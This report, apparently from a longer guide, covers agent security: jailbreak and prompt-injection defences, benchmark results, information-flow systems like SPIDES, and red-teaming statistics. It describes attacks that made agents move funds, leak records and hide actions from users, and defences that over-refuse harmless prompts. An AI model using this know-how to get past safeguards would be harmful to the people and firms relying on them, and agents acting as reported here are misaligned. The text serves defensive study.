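| Safety training | The model declines to write threats | Fewer bad decisions |
| Input classifier | A filter stops a jailbreak before the model reads it | Fewer bad decisions |
| Output classifier | A second model checks the reply before the employee sees it | Fewer bad decisions |
| Tool-call check | A second model rates the risk of each email before the scaffold sends it | Fewer bad decisions |
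| Least privilege | The email tool accepts only the accounts department's address | Less damage |
| Isolation | The assistant browses without access to anyone's logged-in accounts | Less damage |
| Separating instructions from data | Text on the printer's site can supply a price but can't add a step to the job | Less damage |
| Approval | Somebody must confirm every email to an outsider | Less damage |

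Safeguards with different aims are less likely to fail together. A persuasive request that gets past the model may also get past a classifier that reads the same words, but a restriction on which addresses the agent can contact doesn't depend on how persuasive the request was. The position of a check also matters, because a check on the final answer runs too late to stop an email the agent has already sent, and it can pass a safe answer that hides unsafe plans.

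### Sixteen defences against nine jailbreaks

Mia and colleagues tested 16 defences one at a time against nine published jailbreaks, with Llama-3.1-8B writing the final answers. They used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, an existing test set, so each request accounts for two percentage points. All the defences act on the model's input, internal processing or output, and none restricts its tools.

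With no defence, attacks succeeded 34% of the time on average, with rates from 0% to 76% depending on the attack. AutoDAN, which uses a genetic search to evolve readable jailbreak prompts, succeeded most often. GCG, which optimises a suffix added to the prompt, never succeeded. A study that tested only GCG on this model could have reported near-perfect results for every defence, because GCG failed even without one.

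The table shows nine of the defences. The last two columns come from a separate test on XSTest.

| Defence | What it does | Average ASR | ASR with AutoDAN | Harmless prompts refused | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.0% | 76% | 8.0% | 14 s |
| In-context demonstrations | Adds examples of safe behaviour to the prompt | 20.2% | 66% | 7.2% | 13 s |
| Self-evaluation | Has a model check the answer for harm | 17.8% | 44% | 5.2% | 14 s |
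| RPO | Adds an optimised protective suffix | 10.0% | 64% | 57.2% | 150 s |
| Self-Reminder | Adds safety instructions | 6.4% | 20% | 22.0% | 15 s |
| SafeProbing | Looks for signs of harm as the model writes | 5.1% | 12% | 6.4% | 16 s |
| Aligner | Has a second model revise unsafe answers | 4.2% | 2% | 16.4% | 93 s |
| JBShield | Adjusts the model's internal activations | 3.6% | 20% | 87.6% | 11 s |
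| Paraphrase | Rewords the request | 0.7% | 0% | 33.2% | 41 s |
| Prompt Guard | Classifies the input | 0% | 0% | 100% | 14 s |

A defence that performs well on average can still be seriously weak against a particular attack. RPO cut the success rate of CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as code, from 62% to 0%, but it cut AutoDAN's only from 76% to 64%. CodeChameleon also succeeded 24% of the time against Robust Aligned, a defence so strict that it refused every harmless prompt in XSTest.

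Adding a defence can make a model less safe. Aligner reduced the average success rate of the nine jailbreaks to 4.2%, but it raised the attack success rate on XSTest's plain harmful prompts from 2.5% to 23.8%. One possible reason is that Aligner, a second model, sometimes replaced the first model's refusal with an answer.

### What two defences might achieve together

Mia and colleagues did not test defences in combination, so any combined figure would be calculated from their separate results rather than measured. The average attack success rate was 20.2% with in-context demonstrations and 17.8% with self-evaluation.

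Simply multiplying those two figures gives 3.6%, which is too low, because both already include the refusals of the undefended model and the product counts them twice. The correct calculation starts from the undefended 34.0% and asks what share of those successes each defence leaves:

34.0% × (20.2 ÷ 34.0) × (17.8 ÷ 34.0) ≈ 10.6%

So if the two defences failed independently on average, the pair would leave about 10.6%.

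An attacker can choose a stronger attack than the average, though. AutoDAN broke 38 of the 50 requests with no defence, 33 with in-context demonstrations and 22 with self-evaluation, so the demonstrations stopped five successes and self-evaluation stopped 16. If the two defences are combined and neither creates new successes, the best case is that they stop different requests, which leaves 38 − 5 − 16 = 17, or 34%. The worst case is that self-evaluation stops the same five as the demonstrations, which leaves 22, or 44%. Both rates are more than three times the 10.6% implied by the averages.

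AutoDAN needs access to the model's parameters, so an employee could not run it directly against a closed model. Tree search only requires sending messages and reading replies. By the same reasoning, tree search would succeed against the pair between 22% and 24% of the time, still more than twice the average.

### The cost of over-refusal and delay

The defences that stopped the most jailbreaks usually also refused harmless prompts more often. The undefended Llama model refused 8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and 11 of the 16 defences at least doubled that rate. SafeProbing was the only defence to bring the average attack success rate below 10% without increasing over-refusal. But it needs access to the model's internal processing, so a firm that rents a closed model could not add it.

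How often a defense refuses harmless prompts and how much it slows responses also depend on the model. Self-Reminder refused 22.0% of harmless prompts when Llama wrote the answers but 4.8% when Qwen3.5-4B did. SafeProbing hardly slowed Llama but roughly doubled Qwen's response time, from 72 to 141 seconds.

Five of the defences at least tripled Llama's response time. This delay may recur in an agent, because its scaffold can run a check on each plan, tool call and message from another agent. Self-evaluation added less than a second on XSTest, but in Mia and colleagues' tests on AgentHarm requests, it increased the average time from 33 to 104 seconds under the memory attack MINJA and from 122 to 503 seconds under the planning attack TRACE.

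False alarms build up in the same way. A filter that wrongly stops 1% of harmless inputs may seem accurate on single messages, but in a job with 15 separate checks, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%, assuming the errors are independent.

### Two opposite results for Prompt Guard

In Mia and colleagues' experiments, Prompt Guard blocked every attack but also blocked every harmless prompt. Talokar and colleagues put a later version, Prompt Guard 2, in front of the agents in their STING tests. It wrongly flagged only two harmless English prompts but let most of the attacks through.

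The difference could come from how each group set up the filter. The model card for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the first version, describes two warning labels. "Jailbreak" is for text that explicitly tries to override a model's instructions, and "injection" is for text that seems to contain commands directed at a language model. Meta recommends checking users' messages for the jailbreak label only, and checking web pages and other third-party content for both.

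User messages are normally instructions to a language model, so a filter that blocks messages carrying either label could reject almost everything people type. A very low cut-off score could have the same effect. Mia and colleagues don't give the version, label or cut-off when describing their set-up, so neither explanation is confirmed. The harmless prompts also differed, since XSTest's questions deliberately contain alarming words.

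Meta dropped the injection label in *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* because it was too broad to be useful, according to the model card. The new version flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. This is why it did so little against STING, whose attacker poses as an ordinary person with a plausible reason for each request and has no need to mention earlier instructions.

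Talokar and colleagues compared three safeguards on Qwen3-Next, with up to five attack plans per task. The table shows the relative change in each score for English requests.

| Safeguard | Harmful tasks under STING | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 on the user's messages | −3.8% | −1.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation service on messages and replies | −12.5% | 0% |
| An added safety instruction | −38.9% | −5.7% |

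The safety instruction tells the agent to consider the whole conversation and to stop using tools once an illegal purpose becomes clear. It worked much better than either filter, but it would still leave Qwen3-Next with a harm score of about 41%. The reduction ranged from 13.8% for GPT-5.1 to 41.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Because the instruction relies on the judgement of the model it is protecting, it is likely to fail in some of the same cases as the model's own training.

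Talokar and colleagues also tried Llama Guard, another Meta classifier, which can take the whole conversation into account. It rejected 47.2% of the harmless prompts in a preliminary test, and they left it out of the main comparison.

### How companies' own classifier results compare

Meta's own figures for Prompt Guard 2 look far better than the STING results. On a private set of jailbreaks, the larger of its two models caught 97.5% of attacks at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% at the same false-alarm rate. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model caught 88.7% and took 19 milliseconds per check, compared with 92 milliseconds for the larger one.

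Meta also tested the larger model on AgentDojo, a set of prompt injections against agents. The model stopped 81.2% of the attacks at a setting that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%, while three competing classifiers stopped between 12.9% and 22.2%.

A classifier can catch 97.5% of the attacks in one test and barely change the results of another because the attacks differ. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to find known, explicit patterns, and Meta's private test measures how well it finds them. These figures are from 2025 and don't show how well the newer classifiers around models such as Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra perform.

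Even so, Meta makes a reasonable case for a filter with obvious gaps. Many attackers try well-known wording first, and a small, inexpensive classifier can stop them and help a company spot repeat offenders. An attacker who gets past the filter must still get past the model. A prompt that works on the model may also contain phrases the filter detects, so the two safeguards can complement each other. STING's plausible requests, however, contain nothing for the filter to detect.

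### Checking each action

A tool-call check examines the action an agent is about to take rather than the messages it receives. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, July 2025) provides a set of 4,939 actions on 193 real websites for training and testing such checks. Trained annotators rated each action by its consequences. They rated using a search bar as safe, adding an item to a basket as low-risk, and posting a public review or sending an email as high-risk.

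Before each action, the check receives the page's state, the proposed action and the definitions of the risk levels, and returns a rating. If the rating exceeds a limit the user has set, the agent pauses, and the user can approve, reject or change the action.

The frontier models of the time caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Zheng and colleagues then trained a small open-weight model on their data, which raised the proportion it caught from 20% to 76%. They still considered it unfit for high-stakes use, because even a check that caught 95% would miss one high-risk action in 20. Newer models may do much better, but by that standard they would need to catch more than 95%.

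This kind of check can fail independently of the model's refusals because it is based on an action's consequences rather than its purpose. Sending an email counts as high-risk even if the conversation that led to it seemed innocent. For the same reason, the check will interrupt many legitimate jobs, and its value depends on the person who responds to it.

### CaMeL and Progent

Other systems set limits that hold even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach partly because adaptive attackers have repeatedly defeated defences that only lower the probability of a bad decision.

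CaMeL separates the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. It builds on a pattern with two models. A privileged model plans the job but never sees untrusted content, and a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. In the office assistant, it would work roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and plans to find the contract, fetch the printer's web page, extract the prices and email a summary to accounts.
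2. The quarantined model reads the web page and returns the prices. It can't send anything or change the plan.
3. The software stores the prices under a variable name, such as "new prices", and the privileged model refers to them only by that name.
4. Before the email goes out, the software checks where each piece of data came from and whether the firm's policies allow it to go to that address.

Hidden text on the web page might corrupt the prices, but it can't add a second email or change the recipient, even if the quarantined model fails to detect the attack. Mia and colleagues state that this protection assumes the user's request is trustworthy and the policies are correct. Data might also leak through indirect signals or through a series of steps that the policies allow individually.

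Progent applies least privilege to tool calls. A policy lists the tools an agent may use and the arguments each may take. For the printing job, it might allow searches of the contracts folder, visits to the printer's website and emails to one colleague in accounts. Ordinary software checks every call against the policy before running it, so it blocks an email to any other address, whatever reason the agent gives. During a job, Progent automatically accepts policy changes that only remove permissions but requires approval for any that add them.

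Progent has no effect on harmful text that involves no tool call, or on tools that bypass its checks. A vague task makes it hard to write a narrow policy, and a person may approve a change that they should have refused. Checking one call at a time also can't anticipate harm that emerges only from a series of permitted steps, a limitation that Mia and colleagues point out in a similar system, AgentSpec. Some attacks that spread across several components work this way.

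Mia and colleagues describe CaMeL and Progent but did not test either, so it is unclear from the figures for the 16 defences whether these two systems balance protection and usefulness better.

### Tracking information in a browser

Zverev and colleagues built SPIDES to extend this approach to browser agents. It is harder to apply there because a click might open a page or delete an account, whereas an email tool does one known thing. A single web page can also mix the site owner's text, strangers' reviews and the user's private details.

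SPIDES uses information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and tracks them as the data moves. The user lists the websites they trust, and the owners of those sites give each part of a page an integrity label, which records whether the owner vouches for the content, and a reader set, which lists who may receive it. Anything from an unlisted site counts as untrusted and public.

The agent's context, meaning everything it has read so far, has the same two labels, I_ctx and R_ctx. It starts as trusted and public. The scaffold hides a piece of a page behind a variable name if showing it would make the labels of the context stricter:

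hide if (I_ctx = trusted and I = untrusted) or R_ctx ⊄ R

The last part is true when someone who is allowed to read the context isn't allowed to read the new piece. On a shop's page, for example, the agent sees the product's name and price, but a customer's review and the user's saved card number appear only as variables.

The agent has two ways to use hidden text. It can pass the text to an isolated model without tools, whose answer also stays hidden, or it can ask to see the text itself. If it looks at an untrusted review, its context becomes untrusted from then on. If it looks at private data, the reader set of the context shrinks:

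R_ctx ← R_ctx ∩ R

The scaffold then checks each action against fixed rules.

| Action | Condition for going ahead without approval |
|---|---|
| Reading the current page | None |
| Clicking, opening a page or submitting a form on a trusted site | No untrusted data has influenced the action |
| The same actions on an untrusted site, or typing without submitting on any site | No untrusted data has influenced the action, or the site may read all the data involved |
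| Running code | Always blocked |

SPIDES has stricter rules for trusted sites because it assumes that the user has accounts only on those sites. A click there could spend money or delete something, while an unlisted site can at most receive data. If an action other than running code fails its test, the user has to decide.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They built a closed network of 28 imitation websites, with 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed, very pessimistically, that whenever a model had read hostile content, the attacker could dictate its output.

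SPIDES blocked every attack. This follows from its design, so the tests mainly confirm that the software enforces the rules. A system called UCM, which hides content written by other users but doesn't track what the quarantined model returns, let through 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks. SOPGuard, which extends the same-origin policy to agents as Trail of Bits recommended, let through 53.2% to 73.2%. It can't stop an attack that stays within one site, such as a hostile review that triggers a purchase from the same shop. Real models ignore many injections, so the nonzero rates would probably be lower with them.

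Depending on the model, SPIDES agents completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the harmless tasks. Agents did best with SPIDES on two of the five models, and better with no defence or with SOPGuard on the other three. One reason for the good results is that SPIDES hid login details and phishing messages, which kept this content away from the AI companies' own safety classifiers. Those classifiers had blocked Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 on some legitimate tasks. SPIDES therefore reduced the over-refusal caused by another safeguard, which shows that safeguards can interact even when nobody is attacking.

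SPIDES requested 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The experiment assumed an ideal user who always recognises an unsafe request. A real person who must confirm nearly two actions per task may soon stop reading the approval requests.

The main obstacle is that website owners would have to label their pages correctly and keep the labels up to date. A wrong label leaves data unprotected or blocks useful work. SPIDES also can't distinguish all the recipients within one site, so it may allow a leak from a private message to a public comment on the same site.

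### When the user is the attacker

These systems mainly address hostile outside content and offer much less protection when the user is the attacker. CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy, and SPIDES labels the user's prompt as trusted. If an employee persuades the office assistant to email threats to a colleague, the threats are part of the plan, and no outside text has influenced it. SPIDES would allow the equivalent action in a browser without requesting approval, and if it did request approval, the request would go to the employee who is making the attack.

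SPIDES also allows an agent to send private data to any site, as long as no untrusted content has influenced it. This makes sense if the user is honest, because people need to move their own data. But an employee could also use the agent to publish a colleague's home address.

Trusting the user can also mean trusting outside text. If an employee pastes a stranger's email into a request, any instructions in the email get the same trusted label as the employee's own. SPIDES can accept documents separately, with their own labels, but the employee would have to remember to use that option.

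Leaving dishonest users out of these designs is defensible. An employee with access to the firm's email could send the threats by hand, so the agent gives them no new permission. But the agent may give them skill and speed, as the GTG-1002 campaign shows.

Permissions can restrain a dishonest user if somebody else sets them. A Progent policy that the employee can't change would keep medical records in the company, as would an email tool that delivers only inside the firm. The policy would not stop a threatening email to a colleague, because the tool and the address are permitted and only the words are harmful. To catch that email, the firm has to rely on the model's training, a classifier or a human reviewer. These all judge the same text, and the same excuse may work on all three.

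Approval can also work if it comes from someone other than the employee using the agent. If a manager must confirm every large payment, the safeguard does not depend on the employee's honesty, but the manager needs to see what the agent is about to do and why. Few firms would pay someone to approve every email, so this works best for rare, high-stakes actions.

A person who runs an agent on their own computer often sets its permissions too. If that person is the attacker, the remaining safeguards are the model's safety training and any classifiers that the AI company runs on its own servers. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can undo the safety training and avoid the classifiers.

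## What red teaming an agent can show

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before others do. The firm with the office assistant could hire testers to try to make it send threatening emails or leak medical records, with all its safeguards running. The firm could conclude much more from a successful attack than from a failed one.

### What successes and failures prove

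A single success proves that a weakness exists, even after many failed attempts. If a tester gets the assistant to send a medical record to an outsider, the tester should still check that the record left the firm, because agents sometimes invent results. One success doesn't show how often an attack works. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks from a public competition on the same models, and many failed the second time.

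A series of failures only puts an upper limit on the success rate, and only for the kinds of attack the testers tried. Suppose that each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If every one of n attempts fails, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, testers would need 3,000 attempts with no successes.

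In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes a test of 13 open-weight models, including its own, Beam. Each model was given fixed records of agent jobs that stopped just before a harmful tool call, to see whether it would make the call. The test had ten situations in each of 11 categories of harm and ran each situation three times. Beam never made the harmful call in these 330 runs, which puts an upper limit of about 0.9% on the rate at which it would do so in this test. But three runs of one situation are not really independent. If every situation gave the same result each time, the test would amount to only 110 trials, and the limit would be 2.7%.

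An adaptive attacker violates the rule's assumptions more seriously. The rule assumes the next attack is another random draw from the same collection, but an attacker who sees one approach fail will try a different one. Three hundred failed static templates therefore put no upper limit on the success rate of a new kind of attack. Reflection also ran a test in which another model played a malicious user and adjusted its requests to the agent's replies over up to 15 turns. Beam's rate of harmful compliance rose from 0% to 14.5%. Eight of the 13 models had scored 0% on the fixed records but scored between 4.4% and 37.0% in the adaptive test. Part of the rise may come from stricter scoring, since the adaptive test could count a step towards the harmful goal as compliance even if the agent refused later.

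A test also provides less evidence when its attacks resemble each other. Suppose 300 failed attempts consist of 30 tricks in ten wordings each, and all the wordings of a trick succeed or fail together. The test then has 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the success rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which this kind of repetition seems to have mattered. One automated tool found 7,132 working prompt injections against a small model, and another found 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection. After the model was trained on the larger collection, new attacks hijacked it on as many as 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 after training on the smaller one. The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small test, but the larger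 collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. A company that advertises thousands of successful test attacks may therefore have found only a handful of weaknesses.

### The dispute over generic jailbreak suites

Many red-teaming products send an agent a large library of stock jailbreaks. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026) argues that these libraries test whether a system will say something harmful, when the main danger from an agent is what it does. The company sells an alternative that first questions the agent about its tools and data, then designs attacks around them.

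Its evidence comes from a financial assistant that it built for research, with tools for withdrawing money and querying a database. The assistant's risk score was 11 out of 100 with the stock library and 71 with the tailored test. None of the library's attempts to get harmful content succeeded. In the tailored test, the assistant reported moving $440,000 across 88 wallets, and the company's logs confirmed that it had changed the balances. Another attack got it to reveal three users' financial records.

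But the library's attacks also exposed real weaknesses. They got the assistant to reveal its system prompt every time and its tools in about half of the attempts, information an attacker could have used to plan the theft. Prompt injections worked about 20% of the time. The attack that moved the money was also an old chatbot technique, a role-play about a film, and it succeeded on the fifth attempt. It was dangerous because it had the assistant use its own database and withdrawal tools.

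Palo Alto Networks attributes the gap between the two scans' scores to both "system awareness and persistent adaptive attempts", so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. A fairer comparison would put requests for withdrawals into the library's templates and give both methods the same number of attempts.

Some evidence suggests that general attack techniques work across very different agents. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analyses 1,433 winning attacks from a competition the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Many of them did not depend on what the agent was used for. For example, essentially the same trick got a fake executive approval past an expenses agent and multiplied a supply agent's order by 50.

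Palo Alto Networks is right that passing a stock test is almost no evidence that an agent's withdrawals are safe, because the library contains no requests to make one. Its critics can fairly reply that failing such a test is informative and that the test takes few resources to run. A firm can repeat it whenever the model changes, since a new version may be weaker than the last, as Fable 5.1 was at resisting persuasion. So it makes sense to run the library first and to treat a pass as a reason to begin the harder tests.

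In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) extends the criticism to research benchmarks, including AgentHarm. Zou, who helped run the competitions described below, warns that fixed tasks and attacks that don't adapt create a false sense of security. The same warning applies to tailored tests that don't change, such as a set of 50 attacks that a firm writes around its agent's tools and reuses for a year.

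### Separating inherited weaknesses from added ones

Neither a stock library nor a tailored attack shows whether a weakness comes from the model or from the agent built around it. Testers can find out by giving the same 200 harmful requests to the model in chat and to the agent, each with and without a jailbreak, and comparing the four rates. The table gives invented results for three agents.

| Agent | Chat, plain | Chat, jailbreak | Agent, plain | Agent, jailbreak | Likely source of the weakness |
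|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 22% | 3% | 24% | The model |
| B | 2% | 4% | 25% | 27% | The agent's set-up |
| C | 2% | 4% | 3% | 30% | The jailbreak and the set-up together |

The jailbreak works about as well on Agent A's model in chat as it does with tools, so the weakness comes from the model. Better safety training or a filter on users' messages might help. Agent B carries out plain requests that its model refuses in chat, so a filter for jailbreaks would help very little. Its developers should look at the system prompt, the tools and whether the agent has a clear way to refuse.

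Agent C's vulnerability is the easiest to miss. A company that tested jailbreaks only in chat, and tested this agent only with plain requests, would see no rate above 4%. The jailbreak adds 27 percentage points to agent C's rate but only two to its model's rate in chat, an excess of 25 points. The excess is one point for agent A and zero for agent B. With 200 requests per condition, the margin of error on the excess is roughly eight or nine points for agents A and C, so agent C's result is very unlikely to be chance, while agent A's could easily be.

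Testers should also compare individual requests, because similar totals can come from different failures. The jailbreak worked on 44 of agent A's requests in chat and 48 in the agent. If 40 requests are common to both sets, the weakness is mostly inherited, but if only ten are, 38 of the agent's failures are new. Gupta and colleagues' conditioned divergence relies on the same kind of pairing. Each request needs several runs, because a model's answers can vary between runs and make it seem to have gained a weakness.

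The next step is to test the model with only its basic tools, then add components such as web access or memory one at a time, followed by safeguards one at a time. AgentFence did part of this by switching off memory in two designs. Testers should also remove each part in turn from the finished agent. If a filter stops many attacks when it is the only safeguard, but removing it from the finished agent changes nothing, another safeguard is stopping the same attacks.

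The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a test of 11 models in Reflection's agent software, with and without a short instruction to treat tool results as data and ignore any orders in them. On one set of 949 attacked runs, the instruction cut successful prompt injections from 43.4% to 1.1% for a model called Inkling 1T, and from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. The number of harmless tasks they completed hardly changed. All the attacks used one fixed message that posed as the user, so the results don't show how well the instruction would work against an attacker who knew about it. To find out, testers would have to let the attacker adapt after each safeguard is added, with the same number of attempts each time.

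Testers could score the office assistant's actions as well as its words by saving a copy of the files, outbox, permissions and memory before each run and comparing it with their state afterwards. They should record attempted tool calls separately, because a call that a permission check blocked did no damage but still shows that the model complied with the attack. They should also score the final text separately, since it can contain dangerous instructions even if the agent called no tools.

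Each harmful task also needs a matched harmless one, as in AgentHarm. In Reflection's tests of Nemotron 3 Ultra, only 1.2% of the injections in the set of 949 succeeded, and 4.6% in a second set. But even without an attack, the model completed just 60.8% of the harmless tasks in the first set and 21.7% in the second. Reflection attributes the low injection rates partly to the model not acting at all. A later version of such an agent might be more dangerous if it were better at using tools, even if its resistance to attack stayed the same.

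### Two public competitions

Public competitions give many people a reason to keep adapting their attacks. The security company Gray Swan runs the largest ones for agents, with support from AI companies and government institutes. The table compares the 2025 competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), with the one Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026.

| | 2025 competition | Competition reported in 2026 |
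|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Where the attack enters | User's messages or outside content | Outside content only |

The newer competition lasted three weeks and tested only prompt injection. Participants wrote text for an email, file or web page that an agent would read during a task. They could see the earlier conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom can. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent performed the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply.

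Dziemian and colleagues report that participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four belonged to a trial round). Attacks worked more often on agents with ordinary tools (4.8%) than on agents that operated a computer screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

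For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. But successes could keep rising without participants finding new weaknesses, because similar attacks could work many times. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

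To measure transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had broken strong models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks in this set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a partner in the research, highlights the same pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

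Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and participants could reuse a successful idea on other models, which may have raised the transfer rates. Even so, the pattern is useful for anyone building a library of stock attacks. Attacks that broke the strongest models are a much harder test than attacks collected from weak models, so resisting only the latter is very little evidence that an agent is secure.

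The 2025 competition is older but more relevant to jailbreaks, because participants could also type to the agent as its user. These direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for attacks through outside content. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as an illegal purchase, at 4.2% against 36.8%. We can't conclude from these figures that prompt injection is five times as effective, because participants chose their own attacks and the scenarios for the two routes were not matched. But the direct attacks show that people could talk the agents of early 2025 into breaking explicit rules. Every model broke its rules at least once in every type of scenario.

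*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports a test of repeated attempts, using selected attacks that had already succeeded. One attempt broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke close to 100% for most models. Here too, attacks that had broken stronger models transferred well to weaker ones.

Both competitions show that determined people can break agents. Neither tested the same models on the same requests in chat without tools, so they don't show how much of the agents' weakness comes from the models themselves.

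### Why published rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and measure it accurately. Researchers sometimes compare one attack's success on a single try with another attack's best result from many tries. They liken this to judging a new drug better because more of its patients survived for two years than survived for three years on the old one.

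The success rates in the two competitions depend heavily on the denominator. In the newer one, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of those that participants chose to submit for judging after seeing the agent's response. The 2025 competition had 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%, but the paper reports an overall rate of 12.7%. The paper defines its rate per user session, and one session could include several attempts, which probably explains the difference.

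The same model can also look robust when success is measured per attempt and vulnerable when it is measured per scenario. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Outside biology and chemistry, individual attempts rarely worked, but at least one worked in most scenarios.

Definitions of success vary even within a study. In the newer Gray Swan competition, 8.5% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents counted as successful. The agents performed the harmful action about twice that often, but roughly half of those attacks failed the requirements for the final reply. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested defences, counted an automated attack as successful if the agent completed the attacker's task. For attacks by human contestants, the agent also had to complete the user's task.

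The choice of judge can change the result even more. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) had four automated judges score the same 596 responses that people had already labelled. Precision is the share of responses a judge called harmful that people also called harmful, and recall is the share of responses people called harmful that the judge caught. The last column shows the attack success rate that these figures imply for each judge.

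| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

So the same responses could produce a headline rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. The last three judges are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger ones may do much better. Reflection's judge, for example, agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 91.5% of 600 chat responses when classifying refusals. That is accurate enough to detect a 30-point gap between two models but not a 2-point gap. Franco's five-judge panel reduces the influence of any one judge, but the judges on a panel can still make the same mistakes.

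The rule of three also understates the possible success rate when a judge misses successful attacks. If a judge catches only 17.4% of harmful responses, as Qwen2.5-7B did, zero recorded successes in 300 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. Judges may also become less reliable when the attack, the model or the test data changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that a new attack with a higher success rate may simply cause more judge errors.

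Two tests of the same model may not test the same system. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off any extra filters around their models. But Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that every model on Gray Swan's public platform now has its guardrails on, including those in the company's largest contest so far, which offered $300,000 in prizes and released new scenarios until November 2. If attacks succeed less often in the newer contest, readers can't tell whether the model is more resistant, the filter is better, or both, unless the companies say which safeguards were running.
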